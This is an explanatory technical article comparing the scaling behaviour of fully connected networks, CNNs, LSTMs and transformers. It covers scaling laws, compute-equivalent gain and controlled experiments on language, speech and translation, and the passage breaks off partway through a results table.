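# Which deep-learning architectures have scaled well: fully connected networks, CNNs, LSTMs and transformers compared

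## The four architectures and what it means to scale well

A neural network computes its output from its input through layers of simple arithmetic units. Each connection between units has a number called a weight, or parameter, which training adjusts over many examples. The architecture is the fixed plan for how the units connect and which connections share weights. An engineer can change the network's size, data and training method without changing its architecture. Four families of architecture recur in the history of deep learning: fully connected networks (multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs), convolutional networks (CNNs), long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) and transformers. CNNs long set the standard for images. LSTMs and their relatives held the best results on text when *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation.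 Most large language models since then have been transformers or close relatives.

Much of the progress in deep learning has come from training larger networks on more data with more computing power, so it matters how much each architecture improves when scaled up this way. A common view is that transformers "scale", while CNNs and LSTMs run into diminishing returns, at least on language. Testing that view requires knowing how the architectures differ and defining precisely what is supposed to keep improving.

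### From input to prediction

Take two small inputs. One is the fragment "The dogs in the old garden", for which a network must predict the next word. "Are" is a good guess and "is" a bad one, and the word that settles the matter, "dogs", stands four places before the end. The other is a greyscale image of eight by eight pixels that shows a handwritten 7, and the network must name the digit. The image is already a set of 64 brightness values. For text, a lookup table converts each word into a list of numbers, a vector. (Real systems work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

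In a fully connected network, every unit in a layer receives every value from the layer before. The unit multiplies each value by its own weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. For the image, a first layer of 100 units has 6,400 weights, and no two connections share one. For the sentence, with 50 numbers per word, each unit needs 300 weights. One layer is enough to combine "dogs" with "garden", or the top left pixel with the bottom right one, and all the units in a layer can run at the same time. But nothing learned at one position carries over to another. If the sentence started with an extra "So", "dogs" would move to third place, where its values would be multiplied by different weights. The sentence would also be one word too long for the input layer.

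A CNN applies the same small filter at every position. A three-by-three-pixel filter has nine weights, which the network uses to compute one weighted sum at each of the 64 positions. A filter that responds to the horizontal bar of the 7 therefore responds wherever the bar lies. Before any training, the architecture assumes that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing everywhere. Such a built-in assumption about the data is called an inductive bias. Information travels only one pixel in each direction per layer, so a unit needs four layers to depend on the full width of the image. Most CNNs shorten the route by lowering the resolution in deeper layers, a pyramid shape that Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues (2021) describe in *MLP-Mixer*. In the example sentence, a filter that spans the current word and the two before it needs two layers to bring information about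 "dogs" to the last position. The network can compute all positions within a layer at once.

An LSTM takes the words one at a time and carries a memory of fixed size from each step to the next. The memory has two parts, which the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) sets out in detail: a cell state *c*, which can hold information over many steps, and a hidden state *h*, which serves as the output of the step. At each word the network computes three gates, lists of values between 0 and 1, from the new word and the previous hidden state. The forget gate *f* fixes how much of each entry in the cell state survives, the input gate *i* how much new content *c̃* enters, and the output gate *o* how much of the result passes to the hidden state:

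c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t−1) + i_t ⊙ c̃_t  and  h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. In the example, a trained LSTM could store the plural subject at step two and keep the forget gate near 1 for the entries that hold it until step six, when a final layer converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next word. A forget gate near 1 also lets the training signal pass back through many steps without fading, and according to the textbook, a well-trained LSTM can remember information for several hundred steps. Every step uses the same weights, so the sentence can have any length. But step six cannot begin until step five ends, which wastes hardware built for parallel work. The same network can process the image as a sequence of eight rows.

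In a transformer each position draws directly on the others through self-attention. The network computes three vectors from each word: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the query at "garden" with the key at every word and divides by the square root of the keys' length, d_k. A softmax function then turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the new vector for "garden" is the average of all the values under those weights. If "dogs" has a weight of 0.7, most of the result comes from "dogs". For all positions together, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices:

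Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Vaswani and colleagues ran eight such operations side by side in each layer and followed them with a small fully connected network, which processes each position separately with the same weights. The weights that produce queries, keys and values are also the same at every position, while the attention weights depend on the input. These calculations ignore word order, so the model adds a position code to each vector. For next-word prediction, a mask blocks attention to later words, so the model can train on all six positions in one pass. In use, it still generates one token at a time. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, here perhaps sixteen of two by two pixels, and treats each patch as a word.

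The table shows how each quantity grows with the number of positions *n*, the number of values per position *d* and the filter width *k*. The last three rows follow the comparison by Vaswani and colleagues. The first row is arithmetic for a layer that connects *n·d* inputs to *n·d* outputs.

| Layer | Weights shared across positions | Longest path between two positions | Steps that must run in order | Cost of a layer |
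|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | none | constant | constant | n²·d² |
| Convolutional | one set of filters | n/k, or log_k n for filters with gaps | constant | k·n·d² |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | one set for all steps | n | n | n·d² |
| Self-attention | one set for queries, keys and values | constant | constant | n²·d |

For 1,000 positions of 500 values each, the formulas give about 250 billion operations for the fully connected layer, 500 million for self-attention and 250 million for the recurrent layer. Self-attention therefore has the same short path as a fully connected layer but needs a small fraction of the operations, and, as *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) points out, it can handle inputs of varying length. It needs fewer operations than recurrence only when *n* is smaller than *d*. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) also explains that self-attention needs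 a growing store of keys and values, whereas a recurrent network's state stays the same size.

Several later designs combine elements of these architectures. An MLP-Mixer alternates between small fully connected networks applied across image patches and others applied across features. It shares weights so heavily that Tolstikhin and colleagues call it, in the extreme case, a very special CNN. Linear recurrent networks, which include state-space models such as Mamba, keep a fixed-size memory but update it linearly, so training can run in parallel along the sequence. Hybrids combine a few attention layers with recurrent or convolutional ones.

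### The scaling law

Researchers usually track the loss, the average penalty for wrong predictions. In language modelling the penalty for one token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the text continues with "are" and the model gave it a probability of 0.25, the penalty is 1.39; at 0.5 it is 0.69. Over a wide range the loss falls with training compute *C*, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), along a curve of this form:

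L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

*E* is the irreducible loss. After "The dogs in the old garden", a writer may continue with "are", "were" or "barked", and no model can predict which with certainty. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) identify this term with the entropy of natural text. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) set it at 1.9 for one collection of web text, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 15 per cent for the right token. The rest of the formula is the loss that scale can remove. The coefficient *A* sets its size, and the exponent *α* sets how fast it shrinks.

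An invented example shows the difference. In it, *E* is 2 and compute is measured in units of 10^18 FLOP. Network Q's coefficient is one fifth lower than network P's. Network R has the same coefficient as P but a slightly larger exponent.

| Compute (units) | P: A = 2, α = 0.10 | Q: A = 1.6, α = 0.10 | R: A = 2, α = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.60 | 4.00 |
| 1,000 | 3.00 | 2.80 | 2.87 |
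| 1,000,000 | 2.50 | 2.40 | 2.38 |

Q's removable loss is four fifths of P's at every scale, so the two curves are parallel lines on logarithmic axes once *E* is subtracted. R starts with the same loss as P, but its loss falls faster and drops below Q's at a crossover point of about 70,000 units. Someone who stopped testing at 1,000 units would have picked Q as the better design.

The coefficient *A* is comparable only between curves with the same exponent. If the same compute is counted in single FLOP, *A* becomes about 126 for P and 289 for R, which makes R look worse, although it is nowhere worse than P in the table. The coefficient also depends on how the system splits text into tokens, as Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) note in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, so a fair test uses the same tokenization and data.

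### Compute-optimal training and compute-equivalent gain

A compute budget can go into a large model that trains on little text or a small model that trains on a lot. Training is compute-optimal when the division gives the lowest loss for the budget. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 transformers, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted the loss as a function of the parameters *N* and the training tokens *D*:

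L(N, D) = E + A₁/N^p + A₂/D^q

Training compute *C* is roughly 6·*N*·*D* FLOP. To minimise the loss as *C* increases, *N* should grow as C^(q/(p+q)) and *D* as C^(p/(p+q)). Both terms then fall at the same rate, which gives the one-variable law above with α = pq/(p+q), or about 0.15 for the fitted values p = 0.34 and q = 0.28. Since *p* and *q* are fairly close, parameters and data should grow at about the same pace. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reports that other groups have reproduced this finding. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often deliberately use far more, because a small model trained for longer is cheap to run.

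In a comparison of architectures, each curve should join that architecture's best runs at each compute budget. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from experiments on transformers and may not suit LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues therefore trained both their LSTMs and their transformers on 40 tokens per parameter, so that no run would end before its optimum, and took the best loss at each level of compute from the training curves.

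The size of an advantage is easier to grasp in compute than in units of loss. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a measure of this kind, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. If the old method needs a budget *C′* to match the performance of the new method on a budget *C*, the gain is *C′* divided by *C*, with optimal training in both cases. They devised it for improvements made after training, such as teaching a model to use a calculator, but it works equally well for architectures. In the invented example, Q has a gain of 9.3 over P at every scale. R's gain over P is 1 at one unit of compute, 4 at a thousand and 16 at a million. Because R's gain depends on scale, a single number for it would be meaningless without the scale.

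Even at a given scale, the gain depends on whether that scale refers to R's budget or P's. If R has a million units, P needs 16 million to match it, a gain of 16. If P has a million units, the starting point in Gundlach and colleagues' definition, R needs 100,000 to match it, a gain of ten.

### Four meanings of "scales well"

The weakest claim is that the loss keeps falling predictably. The older architectures met that standard years ago. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, found power laws in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, with models that included LSTMs. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, fitted one formula to LSTMs, a transformer and CNNs. They predicted the full-size results from models with a sixteenth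 of the parameters, trained on an eighth of the data, with an average relative error under 5 per cent. The networks were small by later standards (the LSTMs had at most 20 million parameters), so the result is weak evidence of whether the curves hold at a thousand times the size.

Saying that an architecture's loss falls as steeply as that of its best rival is a stronger claim than saying that it falls predictably. P's loss is perfectly predictable, yet P falls further and further behind R. Researchers disagree about whether architecture affects the steepness. Hestness and colleagues concluded that better architectures lower the curve without changing its exponent, whereas Gundlach and colleagues report different exponents for LSTMs and transformers.

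A count of FLOP leaves out the time during which chips stand idle, so an architecture can have an excellent curve against FLOP but a poor one against hours or money. Tolstikhin and colleagues therefore measured processor time as well. Their largest Mixer handled 40 images per second per processor core, against 15 for a vision transformer of similar scale, while its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, was slightly lower (87.9 against 88.6 per cent). FlashAttention, a faster way to organise the attention calculation, saves time without changing the number of FLOP.

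Finally, people may mean that lower loss brings better performance on tasks. There is good evidence for this within one architecture. Hoffmann and colleagues used their formula to train Chinchilla, a transformer with 70 billion parameters, on the same compute as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion, and Chinchilla did better on a large range of tests. Loss predicts performance less reliably across architectures. When Tolstikhin and colleagues trained a Mixer and a vision transformer on ImageNet alone, the two reached very similar training losses, but the Mixer's accuracy on new images was 3 points lower. The Mixer had overfitted more, and measuring the loss on new images would probably have revealed some of the difference. But even that loss is an average, and few tokens in ordinary text depend on a link like the one between "dogs" and "are", so two networks with the same average could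 differ a good deal on those few.

### Diminishing returns, smaller exponents and plateaus

Every power law has diminishing returns. With an exponent of 0.10, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 21 per cent of the remaining removable loss. For network P the successive gains are 0.41, 0.33 and 0.26, and each takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Halving the removable loss takes 2^(1/α) times the compute, which is about a thousand times at an exponent of 0.10 and a million times at 0.05. This applies to transformers too, so saying that LSTMs or CNNs "hit diminishing returns" does not distinguish them from transformers unless it means something more specific.

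Scaling worse could mean having a worse coefficient, in which case the older architecture needs a constant multiple of the compute to match the newer one. It could also mean having a smaller exponent, in which case the multiple grows with scale, though more compute still helps. In the most drastic case, the older architecture reaches a plateau, a range in which more scale brings almost no improvement and the power law no longer holds. The compute-equivalent gain over an architecture with a true plateau eventually becomes undefined, because no amount of compute would let that architecture catch up.

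A plateau in error counts against an architecture only if both the model and the data were growing, because holding either fixed can produce a plateau in any architecture. Hestness and colleagues trained translation LSTMs of 17 and 48 million parameters on increasingly large portions of a data set. The error followed a power law plus a constant, which is the level at which a model of that size runs out of capacity. Rosenfeld and colleagues saw the same levelling off in LSTMs, CNNs and a transformer whenever they enlarged only the model or only the data.

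Plotting total loss on logarithmic axes can also mislead. Each doubling of compute cuts network P's total loss by about 3.3 per cent at the start of the table but by only about 1.3 per cent at the end, although its exponent never changes, because the curve flattens as it approaches *E*. To tell a plateau from this ordinary flattening, one has to subtract *E* first, and the estimates of *E* for text that Gundlach and colleagues collected range from 1.68 to 2.01. The choice of *E* made little difference to the exponents in their own fits, but their models were small and their losses were still well above *E*. Closer to *E*, an error of 0.1 in the estimate would be a large share of the loss that remains above it.

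## Controlled experiments on language and speech: LSTMs against transformers

Two networks must be trained on the same data, with the same tokenization and comparable tuning, before a difference between their scaling curves can be attributed to architecture. Few researchers have done this for LSTMs and transformers over a wide range of scale. Gundlach and colleagues, who did so in 2025, found very little literature on scaling LSTMs. Some experiments increased the amount of data, others the model size or the total compute, which partly explains why they disagree about whether LSTMs have smaller scaling exponents than transformers.

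### Equal slopes among recurrent networks

The view that architecture does not change the scaling exponent goes back largely to Hestness and colleagues, whose 2017 measurements took about 50 years of GPU time. For each task, they divided a training set into portions that roughly doubled in size, spanning two to three orders of magnitude. For each portion, they searched for the model size with the lowest error on held-out data. The curve through these best models shows how error falls with more data when the model is always large enough.

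Their word-level language models predicted the next word from a vocabulary of 10,000 and trained on between 0.1 and 40 per cent of the Billion Word Dataset. They compared LSTMs of two and four layers with recurrent highway networks, which pass the memory through several layers of processing within each time step. In all of them, the loss fell in proportion to the amount of data raised to a power within about 1 per cent of −0.0656. The four-layer LSTMs were about 1.5 per cent less accurate than the two-layer ones but improved by the same proportion with more data.

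The same pattern held in speech recognition. Hestness and colleagues trained two models on up to 11,940 hours of audio. One was Deep Speech 2, which had four LSTM layers on top of two convolutional ones, and the other combined LSTMs with an attention mechanism. In both, the rate of wrongly transcribed characters fell as a power of the amount of training audio, with an exponent of 0.299. They concluded that researchers could test new architectures on small data sets, since an architecture that did better there would be better by the same proportion on large ones.

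But every language and speech model in these comparisons was recurrent, and none was a transformer. Even the speech model with attention used LSTMs to encode the sound. The results are good evidence that changes within the recurrent family don't affect the data exponent, but they provide little evidence about the effect of replacing recurrence altogether.

Tuning also affected how straight the lines were. The word models began to drift above the power law when they trained on 10 per cent of the data set. Hestness and colleagues took the drift as a sign of poor settings, and larger batches and learning rates closed much of the gap. Without this tuning, they would have measured a shallower slope, or what looked like the start of a plateau. The results can be similarly misleading in any comparison where one architecture has had years of tuning at scale and the other has not.

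### Where the LSTM plateau lies

Kaplan and colleagues compared LSTMs with transformers in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained LSTMs of one, two and four layers on the same web text as their transformers, with the same context of 1,024 tokens. They left the embedding table, which converts tokens into vectors, out of their parameter counts because the trend across sizes is clearer without it.

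"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" compares LSTMs and transformers in two plots. The first shows the loss at each position in the context for models of between 400,000 and a few hundred million parameters. The LSTMs did as well as the transformers on early tokens, but they levelled off later in the context while the transformers continued to improve. A note on the plot reads "LSTM plateaus after <100 tokens". The second plot shows the loss averaged over all positions against the number of parameters, with a note that transformers "asymptotically outperform LSTMs due to improved use of long contexts".

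The popular claim that LSTMs plateau confuses these two plots. A given LSTM plateaus as its context grows, gaining almost nothing from more preceding text after about a hundred tokens. The usual explanation is its fixed-size memory. A larger LSTM can still do better than a smaller one by leveling off at the same position but at a lower loss. In discussing the comparison, Kaplan and colleagues give neither an exponent for the LSTMs nor a size beyond which they stopped improving.

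The two plots are nevertheless connected, because a plateau along the context can make the LSTM's curve against parameters shallower without making that curve level off. Kaplan and colleagues found that a transformer's loss falls roughly as a power of the position in the context, and that the power is larger in larger models. In a hypothetical example, a transformer's loss at position *T* is proportional to *T*^(−0.10), and an LSTM matches it for the first 100 tokens and then stays level. Averaged over 1,024 tokens, the LSTM's loss is about 15 per cent higher. If both networks are enlarged so that the power rises to 0.15, and the LSTM again matches the transformer for only the first 100 tokens before levelling off, its average loss falls by about 20 per cent. The transformer's falls by 25 per cent, so the gap between them widens to about 23 per cent.

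In this example, the gap would disappear if the context were only 100 tokens long. Real networks may behave less neatly, because two architectures can tie on early tokens without being equally good at short-range prediction. Kaplan and colleagues also trained transformers with a context of just eight tokens. Even modestly sized ones beat the largest 1,024-token models on the very first tokens, because all of their capacity served those positions. In the comparison with LSTMs, the transformer devoted part of its capacity to long-range context, which the LSTM barely used, so the transformer may be better at short-range prediction than the tie on early tokens suggests.

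Kaplan and colleagues observed that a transformer learns short-range patterns before longer-range ones. A short training run could therefore show a smaller advantage for the transformer over an LSTM than a long one would.

The comparison also does not settle how the architectures rank by compute, which can differ from how they rank by number of parameters. In another experiment in the same work, recurrent transformers, which apply the same layer several times, did slightly better than standard transformers at equal numbers of parameters but slightly worse at equal compute.

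### Speech in 2021 and translation in 2022

Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, compared LSTMs and transformers on audio. They trained the networks to predict upcoming audio from the preceding audio, and measured loss as the absolute difference between the predicted and actual values. For both architectures, the loss fell along a power law as model size and training data increased. Gundlach and colleagues cite the result as an example of steeper scaling for transformers.

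The irreducible loss came out the same for both architectures, and Droppo and Elibol suggest that it is a property of the task and the data. This is evidence against LSTMs levelling off at a higher loss than transformers, at least for sound, because the fit should then have given the LSTMs a higher constant. The practical importance of the difference in slope is less clear, because Droppo and Elibol left the link between this loss and speech recognition accuracy to future work.

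A year later, a study of translation came down on the side of equal exponents. Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, trained models to translate from English into German on up to 512 million sentence pairs. A translation model of this kind has an encoder, which processes the original sentence, and a decoder, which produces the translation. They compared an ordinary transformer, a hybrid with a transformer encoder and an LSTM decoder, and a transformer without a separate encoder. Each had about 300 million parameters, ten times as many as the largest model that Gundlach and colleagues later trained. Bansal and colleagues described the loss with this formula, where *D* is the number of sentence pairs:

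L(D) = K·(1/D + c)^p

When data are scarce, 1/*D* is much larger than *c* and the loss falls as *D*^(−p). As *D* grows, 1/*D* becomes small relative to *c* and the loss approaches a level set by the model's capacity. Bansal and colleagues fitted the results closely using a separate *K* and *c* for each architecture but a common exponent *p*. They describe the loss in the data-limited range as roughly inversely proportional to the fourth root of the amount of data.

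If two architectures have the same exponent *p*, the worse one needs a constant multiple of the data, (K₁/K₂)^(1/p), to match the other at any target loss. If its coefficient is 10 per cent higher and *p* is a quarter, it needs about 46 per cent more sentence pairs. Bansal and colleagues point out that an engineer could then choose between the architectures on other grounds, such as speed. They repeated the comparison of the transformer and the hybrid for Chinese-to-English translation and got the same result.

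The method could have detected a large difference in slope. The exponent fell significantly when Bansal and colleagues replaced human translations in the training data with machine-made ones. They also tuned their settings on the ordinary transformer and carried them over to the hybrid as closely as possible, so any bias should have favoured the transformer.

The finding is limited because the hybrid still used self-attention to process the original sentence and used an LSTM only to produce the translation. The sentence pairs also averaged only about 54 tokens (27.6 billion tokens across 512 million pairs), well short of the distance at which the LSTMs in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment levelled off. Bansal and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not know whether the finding would hold for very different classes of architecture.

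### Fitted exponents against compute

Gundlach and colleagues released their comparison in November 2025 and have since revised it. They trained three families of models on 128-token sequences from C4, a large collection of web text. The first is a modern transformer with components that are now standard. The second, a 2017-style transformer, replaces four of these with older versions: the activation function, the normalization of values between layers, the encoding of word order and the schedule that lowers the learning rate during training. The third is a plain LSTM built on a strong recipe from 2017, without later redesigns such as xLSTM.

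The transformers ranged from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs from 1.6 million to 20.5 million. For each family, Gundlach and colleagues tested eight learning rates at each of eleven widths and fitted a formula that sets the learning rate based on model size. The LSTM recipe called for dropout, which switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting. They left it out because a small LSTM reached a loss of 6.5 with dropout and 5.9 without it.

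They then subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results from 10^16 FLOP upwards. The table gives the fits. R² is the share of the variation in the points that the fitted line captures, and the last column is calculated from the exponents.

| Model | Exponent | Coefficient | R² | Compute needed to halve the removable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 | 0.999 | about 1,700 times |
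| 2017-style transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 | 0.998 | about 2,400 times |
| LSTM, one layer | 0.067 | 39.7 | 0.980 | about 31,000 times |

Gundlach and colleagues compared the compute an LSTM and a modern transformer need to reach two levels of removable loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The gap grows because the LSTM's removable loss falls more slowly with compute, with an exponent of 0.067 against the transformer's 0.093. Dividing the removable loss by 1.36, from 3.4 to 2.5, takes about 98 times the compute for the LSTM (1.36^(1/0.067)) and about 27 times for the transformer (1.36^(1/0.093)). The gap should therefore grow by a factor of 98/27, or 3.6, which is close to the factor of 3.7 between the reported gaps.

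The same reasoning gives a general rule. Write *C*_L for the LSTM's compute and *C*_T for the compute with which the transformer reaches the same loss. Setting the two fitted curves equal and solving for the ratio gives:

C_L / C_T ∝ C_L^(1 − 0.067/0.093) = C_L^0.28

The gap grows by a factor of about 1.9 (10^0.28) for each tenfold increase in the LSTM's budget, and by about 2.4 for each tenfold increase in the transformer's. Extrapolated backwards, the curves cross at about 10^13 FLOP, a thousandth of the compute at which the fits begin, so the transformer was ahead throughout the fitted range.

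The two transformers' exponents differ by only 0.004, and the modern version's advantage over the older one grows by about 10 per cent with each tenfold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues also replaced AdamW, the modern transformer's usual optimizer, with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, in which each update carries over part of the previous one. They again found little difference in slope. If the fits are right, most of the difference between the LSTM and the modern transformer comes from the change of architecture in 2017, and very little from the refinements made since.

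Gundlach and colleagues also fitted the irreducible loss separately for each family, within limits of 1.3 and 2.2. The fitted values were close to 1.9 for all three, and Droppo and Elibol had similarly found a common value for speech. The LSTM's curve is shallower than the transformer's, but there is no sign that it would level off at a higher loss.

### How firm the LSTM exponent is

These models are very small. A removable loss of 2.5 means a total loss of 4.4, at which a model typically gives the right token a probability of just over 1 per cent. The reported gaps also lie near or beyond the edges of the range the experiment covered. The transformer reaches the easier threshold at about 10^15 FLOP, a tenth of the compute at which its fit begins. At that threshold, Gundlach and colleagues found a gap of 5.9 from individual training curves, compared with 7.9 from the fitted lines.

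The figure of 29 at the harder threshold, a removable loss of 2.5, seems to depend on extending the LSTM's fitted line to about eight times the compute of its largest run. That run trained a model with 20.5 million parameters on 40 tokens per parameter, which took about 10^17 FLOP by the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. The fitted line does not reach the threshold until about 8 × 10^17 FLOP. Within the range the experiment covered, the rounded fits give a gap of about 7 times at an LSTM budget of 10^16 FLOP and about 14 times at 10^17 FLOP.

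The LSTM's points also fit a line less closely, with an R² of 0.98. Almost any smoothly falling curve gives a high R², even one with a slight bend, and a bend would make the exponent depend on where the fit starts. Gundlach and colleagues give a margin of ±0.001 for the exponent, which covers scatter around the line, but they expect tuning, the irreducible loss and the choice of data to matter more.

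Gundlach and colleagues used single-layer LSTMs, but they also tested whether a second layer would help. Two-layer LSTMs did worse at every size they tried and had a smaller scaling exponent. Hestness and colleagues had likewise found four layers slightly worse than two. More layers might still help a much larger LSTM.

The size of the vocabulary also complicates the comparison. The largest LSTM was 384 units wide, and its embedding table, with a row for each of 50,257 tokens, held 19.3 million of its 20.5 million parameters. That left about 1.2 million for the recurrent layer. In the largest transformer, the table held 12.9 million of 29 million parameters. The transformers also grew deeper, up to 16 layers, while the LSTMs only grew wider. The exponent of 0.067 therefore describes LSTMs in which recurrent weights are a small share of the parameters. It could be larger or smaller in LSTMs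 with hundreds of millions of recurrent weights.

Gundlach and colleagues also cut off the LSTM's gradients at 32 tokens, so an error in predicting one token could adjust the weights only through the preceding 32 steps. The transformer's training signal reached across all 128 tokens. Since the LSTMs in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment used context up to nearly 100 tokens, the cutoff may have hurt the LSTM's performance.

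The short sequences had the opposite effect, because they left out the long contexts where transformers have their clearest advantage. Short sequences do not by themselves discredit the transformer fits, since *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) used two-layer transformers with a context of 100 tokens to reproduce several essential results about language scaling.

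Kaplan and colleagues' LSTMs matched transformers early in the context, so it is still puzzling that Gundlach and colleagues found such a large gap within 128 tokens. The gap arises partly because Kaplan and colleagues compared models with equal numbers of parameters outside the embedding table, while Gundlach and colleagues compared models at equal compute, and their LSTM used most of its compute to turn its short memory vector into scores for 50,257 possible tokens. Imperfect training of the LSTM could explain some of the rest.

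Gundlach and colleagues write that thorough tuning at every scale might improve the LSTM's scaling, and that finding good settings for transformers took the field many years. They have reason for caution, because later researchers traced errors in Kaplan and colleagues' transformer exponents to small models, uncounted embedding parameters and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. The LSTM exponent has no outside check, whereas the transformer exponent of 0.093 falls within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that another group obtained using the same tokenizer and slightly different data.

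Between 10^16 and 10^17 FLOP, the LSTM's fitted removable loss falls from 3.36 to 2.88. With the transformer's exponent, it would have fallen to 2.72. Better tuning would therefore remove the whole difference in slope over that range if it lowered the LSTM's loss by about 0.17 at the upper end and left it unchanged at the lower end. Removing dropout changed the loss of one small LSTM by 0.6, so a correction of the required size is plausible, but it would have to help large models without affecting small ones.

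A smaller error would change how fast the gap grows, but transformers would still have the steeper slope. In their sensitivity analysis, Gundlach and colleagues vary the difference between the exponents by 25 per cent either way. If the LSTM's exponent accounts for the whole change, each tenfold increase in its compute multiplies the gap by between 1.6 and 2.2. The speech result and the parameter curves of Kaplan and colleagues also suggest a steeper slope for transformers, so it is more likely than not. It is much less certain that the gap doubles with every tenfold increase, and the error in that estimate compounds with each tenfold step beyond 10^17 FLOP.

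### Equal data exponents with unequal compute exponents

Hestness, Bansal and their colleagues could be right about data and Gundlach and colleagues right about compute, because Hoffmann and colleagues' formula has separate exponents for parameters (*p*) and data (*q*). An experiment that increases the amount of data, and always uses a large enough model, measures *q*. An experiment that divides a growing compute budget optimally between parameters and data measures pq/(p+q), which depends on both. An architecture can therefore improve as quickly as another when given more data, but more slowly when given more parameters.

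For Hoffmann and colleagues' transformers, *p*, the exponent for model size, was 0.34 and the compute exponent was 0.15. A hypothetical LSTM with the same data exponent *q* but a *p* of 0.20 would have a loss curve parallel to the transformer's when plotted against data. Its compute exponent would be 0.12, however, so the ratio of its compute to the transformer's at equal loss would grow by a factor of about 1.7 for every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute budget.

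The measurements of Hestness and colleagues include mild cases of this kind. Their two-layer and four-layer LSTMs had the same data exponent, 0.0656, but the best model size grew as the 0.69th power of the data for two layers and the 0.78th power for four. If compute is proportional to model size times data, the loss falls with compute with an exponent of 0.0656/1.69, or 0.039, for two layers and 0.0656/1.78, or 0.037, for four.

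For the character-level models, which optimizer scales better depends on whether scaling is measured against data or compute. Loss fell slightly faster with data under Adam than under stochastic gradient descent (exponents of 0.0954 and 0.0936), but the best model size also grew faster under Adam. Converted to compute in the same way, the exponents are 0.050 for Adam and 0.053 for gradient descent. These differences are small, and the conversion ignores repeated passes over the data.

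Exponents from different experiments are not comparable, even when they are nearly equal. The data exponent of 0.0656 for word-level LSTMs is close to the compute exponent of 0.067 that Gundlach and colleagues found, but only by coincidence. Hestness and colleagues fitted the total loss against data, whereas Gundlach and colleagues fitted the part of the loss above 1.9 against compute. The same architecture can also have very different exponents on different text. Hoffmann and colleagues' compute exponent for transformers is about 0.06 higher than that of Gundlach and colleagues, which is more than twice the difference between the transformer and LSTM exponents in the 2025 experiment.

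Bansal and colleagues' translation formula also allows architectures to differ in how much they gain from more parameters, because each model has its own capacity limit *c*. All three architectures had about 300 million parameters, so the comparison could not show whether that limit falls more slowly in the hybrid as the model grows. A test would require training LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on many different amounts of the same text, with several context lengths. If the LSTM's weakness lies mainly in its use of distant text, its exponents should match the transformer's on passages of 50 tokens and fall behind as the passages get longer.

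## Controlled experiments on text: convolutions and other alternatives to the standard transformer

Gundlach and colleagues stopped at 29 million parameters, but Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) had already tested other alternatives to the transformer at much larger sizes in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*. Their experiment tests whether convolutions and other substitutes for self-attention keep up with the transformer as models grow. They trained over 100 models of ten architectures and report sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, although the largest model in their main results has 29.6 billion. None of the models was an LSTM, so the experiment can't show how LSTMs scale. The closest was the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly but carries no memory from one word to the next.

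### Ten architectures under one recipe

Tay and colleagues gave each model an encoder and a decoder and followed the recipe of T5, a transformer from 2019. The models learned to fill in short spans missing from C4 web text, and each trained for 2^19 steps (about 524,000), whatever its size. Every model was then trained further on a mixture of language tests: GLUE, the harder SuperGLUE, and SQuAD, in which the model has to find a question's answer in a passage.

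Most of the architectures were modified transformers. The Performer, for instance, approximates attention using computation that grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square. Two architectures replaced self-attention with convolutions. A lightweight convolution applies a short filter to each feature of the word vectors separately, and groups of features share filter weights. A dynamic convolution computes new filter weights at each position from the word there. The MLP-Mixers used their position-mixing layers only in the encoder, because Mixers had not been shown to generate text well one token at a time.

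The table gives the loss and the GLUE score at four model sizes: Small (about 60 million parameters), Base (about 220 million), Large (about 740 million) and XL (2.3 to 2.9 billion). Tay and colleagues report the loss as negative log-perplexity, so a loss of 1.76 appears as −1.76 in their results.

| Architecture | Measure | Small | Base | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Loss | 2.02 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
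| | GLUE | 78.1 | 83.8 | 86.4 | 87.8 |
| Lightweight convolution | Loss | 2.10 | 1.95 | 1.76 | 1.75 |
| | GLUE | 71.8 | 73.8 | 76.8 | 73.3 |
| MLP-Mixer | Loss | 2.15 | 1.90 | 1.73 | 1.61 |
| | GLUE | 65.4 | 64.4 | 52.2 | 57.3 |
| Performer | Loss | 2.44 | 2.23 | 2.16 | – |
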